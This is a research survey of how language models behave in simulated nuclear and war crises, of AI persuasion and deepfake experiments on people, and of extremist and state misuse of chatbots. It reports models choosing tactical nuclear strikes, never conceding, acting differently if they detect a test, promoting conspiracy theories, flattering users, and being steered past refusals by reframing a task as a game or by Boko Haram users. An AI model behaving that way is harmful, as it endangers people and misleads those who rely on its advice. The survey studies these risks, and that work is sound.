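*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tests which considerations make a language model more willing to invade. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set each of seven facts to high or low, giving 128 combinations, and ran each combination 100 times in each of five scenarios, for a total of 64,000 answers.

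The average rating was 35. Strong public support for the war raised it by 26 points, and a good chance of quick victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered the rating by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, economic damage by 7 and heavy civilian deaths in the invaded country by 6. Together, these four reductions offset only about 60% of the combined increase from public support and a good chance of quick victory.

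If ideological propaganda hardened public opinion, a leader who consulted a language model that gives weight to public support would get more warlike advice, even though the dispute itself had not changed. The leader would then feel pressure both from the public and from advice that seemed independent but only reflected public opinion.

Other models did not all behave this way. Chupilkin gave four of them a scenario resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and their average ratings for willingness to invade ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Strong public support raised GPT-4o's rating by only 1 point. The models also responded differently to some changes in the scenario, although Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to invade when victory was likely, and 19 points more willing when the opportunity to act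 was about to close. The closing opportunity made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

Time pressure had a larger effect in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

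The models readily used nuclear weapons on a limited scale. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario that contained it. Still, the result suggests a way ideology could matter, because followers of some ideologies believe that a decisive moment has come. A leader who described a crisis to a model in those terms might be setting a deadline that the facts did not justify.

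The language models never used any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when they were losing badly. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The players mostly behaved as if aggression called for more aggression, which is the condition under which a provocateur can succeed in Baliga and Sjöström's model of provocation.

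### Changing the country or the language

Telling a model which country it is advising can change its recommendation. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, swapping the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

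*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a different pattern for nuclear decisions. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers.

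North Korea is also the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states that Althaus and colleagues class as clearly under a fanatical ideology. Ideology may explain the result, but so may the small economy, powerful enemy and long record of nuclear threats that the name "North Korea" brings to mind. The rest of the ranking does not follow regime type. France came out close to Russia, and China just below Britain. Military doctrine may explain part of the ranking. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers written for China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

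The benchmark also tested language that an ideological leader might use. The researchers added a sentence saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival, and then another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, they significantly increased nuclear recommendations from three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, though changing the country usually had a larger effect.

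The country where a model was developed did not reliably predict its advice. GLM, a Chinese model, recommended nuclear options most often, at 23%, and DeepSeek, also Chinese, had a high rate too, but ERNIE, another Chinese model, had the lowest rate of all eight models, at 8%. Solopova and colleagues similarly found that the two models that differed most from the rest were Qwen, which is Chinese, and Grok, which is American. These results do not rule out national differences on other subjects, such as the history or legitimacy of a particular government.

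The language in which a model reasons can matter more than either. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. Their instructions were to win and did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, their side was already certain to win, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched one in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese.

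Touchent then kept the English instructions for Claude Sonnet and changed only the language of its reasoning. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs that the instructions had left out. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may explain this, which is plausible but unproven because nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the models' training text.

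This is the best evidence in these studies that values absorbed from a culture can change a model's decision in a crisis. It does not show that other languages generally make models more peaceful, since Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every run in French and Portuguese, far more often than in English. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

### Hawks, pacifists and nationalists

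Researchers can also give a model a persona, a description of the character it is to play. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath. This made no significant difference to any model's choices. It was not the only such test, however, and its result alone does not show that a simulated zealot would behave like anyone else.

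In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) simulated a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, and found that armed conflict was more common when leaders were hawkish. Each leader was either a dove, who wanted to avoid war no matter what, or a hawk. Crimsonia's hawk wanted to unify the Crimsonian people and Azuristan's hawk wanted to preserve the country's sovereignty, each "even if it requires starting a war". Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, in 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia had a hawk, and in 14 of 20 when both countries did.

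Crimsonia's hawk is the closest thing in these studies to an ideological actor, since national unification is a nationalist aim. Making only Crimsonia's leader a hawk raised the number of wars from 1 to 4 in 20 games, a small difference that could easily be chance. The large increase came when Azuristan's leader also became willing to fight, but Hogan and Brennen did not test a hawkish Azuristan against a dovish Crimsonia. The hawks' instructions also mentioned starting a war, so the game partly measured whether the model followed its instructions.

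The two studies may disagree because one described the players' temperament and the other gave them goals. If so, telling a model what its fanatical leader wants may change its behavior much more than telling it only that the leader is a fanatic, which may have little effect. What a model is told about its country can matter too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which used six invented nations, reports that the descriptions of those nations were central to how the models behaved.

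In Payne's games, the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and theatrical. Gemini, playing that leader, once wrote that it could "separate my public ideological fervor from my private pragmatic calculations". This resembles the pragmatic compartmentalization that Althaus and colleagues attribute to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. But Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, so its description of itself as pragmatic deserves little trust.

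### The experiment that would isolate ideology

None of these studies changes a leader's ideology while keeping the rest of the crisis the same. Such an experiment is feasible, since *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a persona can change the political views a model expresses, at least in English and on one political test. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that a model's "ideology" is a pattern in its answers that depends heavily on its role and the wording of the question, and need not reflect any belief.

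The experiment could use the worked example of Fearon's bargaining model, in which each side is equally likely to win a war and a leader with no ideological aim should accept any share above 0.4. The researchers would then change only the leader's outlook. The leader might be a religious believer, a nationalist or a revolutionary, each in a moderate and a fanatical version. None of the descriptions should mention a willingness to start a war. Comparing these leaders with an equally ambitious one who wanted only wealth or security would show whether ideology had an effect beyond ambition.

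The model would state its side's chance of winning and the smallest share it would accept. Suppose the fanatical version put the chance at 0.75 and demanded 0.65, but dropped its demand to 0.4 after reading a reliable estimate that the chance was even. The ideology would be raising the demand by making the model overconfident. If the model accepted the estimate and still demanded 0.65, the ideology would be making it value the fight or the prize itself.

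Changing the opponent's ideology as well would test Haas's argument that ideological distance makes governments feel threatened. The experiment would also need far more games than most of these studies used. By ordinary statistical standards, reliably detecting a rise in the frequency of war from 20% to 30% takes about 300 games of each version, while Hogan and Brennen ran 20.

Even a clear result from the experiment would be good evidence about the advice an ideological leader might get from a model, but much weaker evidence about how the leader would act. A model learns how fanatics behave from what people have written about them, much of it by their enemies, so it might reproduce a stereotype of the fanatic who never compromises.

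### How far the results apply to real crises

The same model can look peaceful or reckless depending on the game, as the results for GPT-5.2 show:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Advise a real nuclear-armed state, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state against another | 17% of games |
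| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Win a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Some of these figures count single answers and others count whole games, but they differ too much for any one of them to represent how readily GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons in general. Touchent's instructions made a strike free of risk and rewarded only victory, which gave the model little reason not to strike.

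*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) let models answer in their own words and found that rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the model's ordinary randomness did. In the nuclear benchmark, models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who wanted one of those answers could repeat the question until the model gave it.

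The models also face no personal danger, whereas a real leader who orders a nuclear strike may die in the retaliation. It is unclear whether a model treats the scenario as real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Touchent presented the scenario as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model might behave better than it would in real use if it detects a test, and worse if it treats the scenario as a board game. Refusals could prevent some harm in practice, but Touchent's experiment shows that a user can get around them by describing the task differently.

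Fixed menus can also distort the results. When the nuclear benchmark let models reject all the listed options, they did so in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed conditional cooperation instead, which the original menu had not offered. A model that seems unwilling to compromise may sometimes only lack a suitable option. Payne's menu did include concessions, so a missing option does not explain his result.

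Most of these games also give the model more power than it is likely to have. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to draft options or summarise intelligence, and its effect then depends on how people respond. The nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) takes a promising approach by comparing models' actions in a dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that its models mirror human leaders or states.

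The results also go out of date quickly. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the ordinary models and GPT-4 was one of the most restrained, although the same company made both. The most recent models in these studies include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, and the results show no steady trend towards caution or aggression that could be used to predict how those would behave. Studies from 2024 to 2026 have found that models are sensitive to goals, wording and deadlines, and this finding has lasted longer than any model's ranking. It is the most important finding for ideological leaders, because they would write the instructions.

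## Experiments on people: AI persuasion, fabricated media and AI advice

People make the decisions in a real crisis, and AI can influence them by trying to persuade voters, showing voters events that never happened, and advising the officials who choose a response. Researchers have tested each of these on people, but usually separately and rarely in a scenario about war.

### How far AI can shift political views

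*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement before and after discussing it with a language model instructed to change their minds. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

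A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4. That loss would matter in a long election campaign, but much less in a crisis that peaks within days.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. A model that focused on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point. Emphasizing information also reduced accuracy. A 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to emphasize information, and 78% of the time otherwise. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

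Persuasion of this kind also takes few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from another. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. A movement could run such a model itself, without a developer's safeguards.

Movements often want action more than agreement. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. Stressing information, the best way to change attitudes, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.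 The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mostly among people who did not.

An ideological group may therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. As in Yugoslavia, an active minority can look like a majority. But signing a petition takes little effort, and these results do not show that a chatbot could get people to march, enlist or attack anyone.

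### Conspiracy theories

AI can also weaken the beliefs that extremists rely on. In two experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with a model that argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its answers. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

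This method also works soon after a shocking event, when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One theory about Kirk's death blamed Israel, the kind of accusation that could damage relations between states. Conversations with the model reduced belief in participants' chosen theories by about 7 points after each event, and worked better than a list of known facts. The conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

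A model can promote conspiracy theories about as well as it can debunk them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans to talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, which used a model without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily.

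A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These results are encouraging for products from careful companies, but an ideological group would not give its model that instruction or arrange a correction afterwards.

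### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

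The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a monthly payment, the effect was 1 percentage point for the campaign and 21 for the conversation.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to create more openings. A passing mention also had a weak effect on the people it reached, estimated at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

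A crisis would give a chatbot more chances to influence users, but perhaps not many more. The war in Iran came up in only 0.7% of conversations on the platform. A determined government might still have more influence than Velez and colleagues did, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a government could also change the chatbot's training or the sources it draws on.

In one study, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). But in another, a short warning before a conversation helped people resist political persuasion by AI (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026).

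### Whether people can spot fabricated media

People now find it hard to tell some AI-made video from real footage. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real. They identified 79% of the AI clips made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written description. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI.

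Viewers judged 57% of the clips made from text and 64% of the real ones to be real. If a social media feed contained equal numbers of each, a clip that a viewer judged to be real would have only a 53% chance of being real. The sample was small and the clips were not about a crisis, but the result suggests that untrained viewers can barely tell the best fakes from real clips.

In five experiments with 2,215 participants, fabricated speeches were harder to recognise as fabricated with a computer-generated voice than with an actor's (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*).

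### Fabrications and support for war

A convincing fake can damage a politician's reputation without changing what people want their government to do. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fabricated scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults found that deepfakes changed opinions of the politician but not broader political beliefs.

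There is less evidence on foreign policy. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, surveyed Americans on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and again two years later. Some false Russian justifications for the war reduced support for sanctions and military aid, and highly emotive claims were especially likely to have an effect. Propaganda can therefore make the public less willing to confront an aggressor, as well as harden opinion.

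False claims can also build support for a fight. Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence* describes a study in which two groups, of 252 and 312 people, readily believed leaders who presented their aggression as self-defence, and therefore supported them more. ChatGPT also accepted the false accounts, so a chatbot could mislead officials who ask it to assess a rival's claims.

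Video may strengthen such claims less than people fear. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) found that an AI-generated video of an international scenario shifted policy preferences no more than a long written account did. But participants knew they were in a survey, whereas during a crisis a fabricated video might matter mainly because people treat it as proof that an attack took place. A more direct test would present a fabricated attack as news and measure support for retaliation before and after a correction.

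A correction may not undo the damage. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* found that corrections did not change people's views of the war. This is also partly reassuring, because if views of a war do not depend much on particular facts, a particular lie may not change them much either.

### Warnings and the dismissal of real evidence

People can be influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a video of a fictional official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was −0.29 when noise covered the confession and 2.14 when people heard it in a deepfake without a warning. A warning that this particular video was a deepfake lowered the average to 0.62, removing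 about 63% of the video's effect. Some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession.

Each group had only 34 to 48 people. The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the warning as part of the story. It is also unclear how often a warning would reach people before they saw the video.

Warnings can discredit real evidence as well. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled a real version of the confession as a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered it to 1.49. In a later experiment with a different story, the false label made no significant difference. In two survey experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow also found that general warnings made people distrust real political videos without helping them to spot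 fakes.

A guilty person or government can dismiss genuine evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* on more than 15,000 Americans, using real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly did not when it was a video. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* speculates that better synthetic video has since extended the effect to video evidence.

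People can also reject true material without a politician's encouragement. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes this happening in Sudan's war and attributes it mainly to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. Partisan bias may affect judgements of authentic political video more than judgements of fabricated video, according to a summary of *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025).

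*Seeing is disbelieving* used surveys and records of the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq, and found that people close to the fighting were better at recognizing wartime lies. In a dispute between distant states, most of the public lacks the direct experience that could help them do this.

### Relying on AI advice

AI could affect a crisis without changing public opinion if it misled officials. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that language models' fluent answers lead people to credit the models with judgement they don't have, which makes automation bias worse. They also warn that leaders may be tempted to hand over responsibility for a hard decision. The paper doesn't test these claims experimentally, and experiments on security tasks have mostly used ordinary adults rather than officials.

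Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, an effect that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training might therefore make officials more likely to defer to AI, though the study compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

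People can rely far too much on AI advice when the evidence is unclear. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether targets in a simulation were enemies or civilians. A robot then gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their decision, participants reversed it in most cases and became much less accurate. They had no colleagues to consult and no real lives at stake, so a trained military team might do better.

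Flattery from AI could make a leader less willing to compromise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people on personal quarrels. Flattering answers made participants surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated those answers as better. Similarly, when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models discuss conspiracy theories, participants rated the arguments of the model that promoted the theory higher than those of the model that debunked it.

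A quarrel with a friend is very different from a dispute over territory, and a head of government has advisers who can object. But if the effect carries over to leaders, AI could narrow the bargaining range even when its estimate of the military odds is correct, because a leader who is more convinced of being in the right may demand more.

### Whether leaders pay a price for backing down

Even a leader who privately wants to compromise may fear the public's reaction. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the support a leader loses by making a threat and then backing down. In an experiment for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz told some Americans that a president had stayed out of a foreign conflict and told others that the president had threatened to use force and then done nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second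 group.

Later experiments suggest that leaders can often avoid much of this cost. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) showed that part of the disapproval of leaders who back down is for having threatened force at all, so not all of it pushes them to fight. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) found that a president who backed down lost less support after explaining that new information had changed the decision. Proof that a video was fabricated would be an excellent explanation of this kind, provided the public believed it.

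Leaders of authoritarian states may also lose public approval when they fail to carry out a threat. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports survey experiments in China in which people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk even when nothing followed, and they accepted restraint more readily when the government promised future success. An ideological government that controls its own propaganda can therefore stir up anger and still leave itself room to back down.

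All these experiments measure approval in an imagined crisis. They do not show how much approval a real leader would give up to avoid a war. That also depends on elections, rivals and the armed forces.

### From opinion to war

For AI persuasion to cause a war through public opinion, it must reach enough people, change their views, and leave the leader unable or unwilling to resist them. On the evidence so far, reach is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose 47% of adults support a war and a movement wants a majority. If an open conversation raises support by 21 points, as it did for the monthly payment, at least one adult in seven would have to have one. The covert method raised support by only about 1 point, so it would fall short even if every adult used the movement's chatbot for eight weeks. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised subjects.

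A government with its own television channels and a popular chatbot could reach its own citizens much more easily than foreign audiences. In a 19-country survey that Becker (2024) describes, 23% of respondents believed Russia's claim that the United States was financing bioweapons in Ukraine, and 14% believed that antisemites and neo-Nazis ran the Ukrainian government.

The link between public opinion and a leader's decision is the least tested. AI may influence that decision without persuading the public, since a leader could mistake AI-generated opinions for the public's. Experiments on voters cannot measure that danger because the AI would be misleading the leader.

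## What extremist movements and state-backed campaigns have done with AI

Experiments show how AI could influence people in a crisis, but not whether extremists or governments have managed to use it that way. Evidence of use comes from AI companies that ban accounts, police and prosecutors, researchers who monitor extremist channels, and former fighters. Most of it shows people using AI to speed up work they already did. The most worrying evidence comes from a jihadist insurgency in Nigeria.

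### Propaganda and recruitment

Extremists first used generative AI mainly for propaganda. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes fake al-Qaeda posters, neo-Nazi images on Telegram and AI-made jihadist songs. During riots in Dublin, far-right groups shared images of muscular white Irishmen protesting together. The images were obviously artificial, but they still conveyed the message.

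AI translation may matter more across borders. In 2014 and 2015, Islamic State published a magazine in several languages by relying on translators or affiliates who knew them. Its supporters have since used AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements, so a small group can now address people in many countries.

AI can also imitate a crowd. In 2022 the AI developer and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum full of racist content, and used a bot to post tens of thousands of new messages there. Regular users took a long time to work out why the board was suddenly so busy. But Kilcher was not running an extremist campaign, and his bot did not need to fake an identity because people post on 4chan anonymously. A government with its own investigators should be harder to fool than the board's users were.

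There is less evidence that chatbots recruit people. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of British terrorism law, warned that chatbots could radicalise users, but an analysis for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questioned the evidence behind the warning. Experiments have shown that a model can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory, but taking up arms is a much larger step.

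Baele judged that extremists' use of AI remained "sporadic and disjointed", but evidence from Nigeria suggests that at least one movement had become much more organised.

### How Boko Haram used chatbots

Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, which has two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. The former members said both factions had set up specialist AI units, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to commanders or the unit, which consulted several commercial chatbots and sent back answers.

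Interviewees said the factions used AI to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, make explosives more powerful and review attacks afterwards. One former fighter said that after losing 60 of 200 men in an attack, the group learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The chatbots sometimes refused requests, but trained users found ways around this.

These are the recollections of a small number of people who left the group, and nobody has checked most of them against records of attacks. They mostly concern 2023 and 2024, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, so safeguards may have improved since. The study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Still, interviews can uncover uses that leave no public trace. Earlier researchers relied mainly on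 what they could see online, which may be why they thought jihadists used AI for little except propaganda.

### AI-assisted plots

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by ICCT, a research institute in The Hague, counts plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI. By October 2026, ICCT had identified at least eleven since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. The count covers the use of AI to help prepare violence and excludes propaganda.

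The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not count plots in which the use of AI was never discovered. But the count does not measure how much harm AI has caused. As people switch from search engines to chatbots, more plotters will use AI, and the count will rise even if AI makes nobody more dangerous.

Other figures come from tests in which researchers pose as attackers. The German broadcaster DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 AI models, and that 32% of the requests produced usable information. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes a similar test, in which federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These tests show that help is available, but not how often attackers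 ask for it or whether they could act on it.

Many of the known attacks would probably have gone ahead without AI. Boko Haram's insurgency began in 2009, long before chatbots like ChatGPT, though AI may have made some of its later attacks deadlier. An al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, according to Tech Against Terrorism findings reported in McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The cell was already organised, and jihadists had shared bomb-making instructions since long before chatbots, so AI more likely saved the cell time than made the attack possible.

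AI's effect on attackers who act alone is harder to judge. Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II on Christmas Day 2021, had intense conversations with a Replika companion chatbot, and Baele writes that these played a role in his resolve. A person with no accomplices has the most to gain from a machine that offers encouragement and advice, so if any plots depended on AI, they were most likely those of lone attackers. Police in Montreal alleged in 2026 that a teenager with an extremist ideology had used AI while possibly planning a school attack, but they have not released enough detail to show whether it made a difference.

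### Politically motivated hackers

It is harder to say how much AI has helped politically motivated hackers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) summarises OpenAI's findings that hackers were adding AI to their existing tools rather than developing new methods based on it. Russian-language groups, for example, had tried to use it to improve their malware.

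A hacker's language does not reveal whether they work for money, a cause or a government, and the same malware could serve all three. An AI company can therefore identify people who misuse its models for hacking more easily than it can tell which of them are ideologically motivated. Skilled state hackers could also mislead investigators without a chatbot, as they did when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics and left a false trail to North Korea.

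### Campaigns linked to Russia, Iran and China

More is known about covert propaganda, because OpenAI regularly describes the accounts it bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one campaign from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They appeared to control a supposed research centre that studied Indian communities there, and its local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

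The operators' most successful hoax involved schools in Peru. They said they had impersonated an education authority and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

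OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale runs from 1 to 6, and the top category is for campaigns that bring about a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian campaign was the first of Category 5 that OpenAI had disrupted. Other campaigns reached far fewer people:

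| Campaign | Measured reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data | One platform, little or no engagement | 1 |
| Focus Lens News, a supposed news account | Several platforms, few shares by real people | Low 2 |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank | Several platforms, some signs of a real audience | Low 3 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Public reaction from a European politician | 5 |

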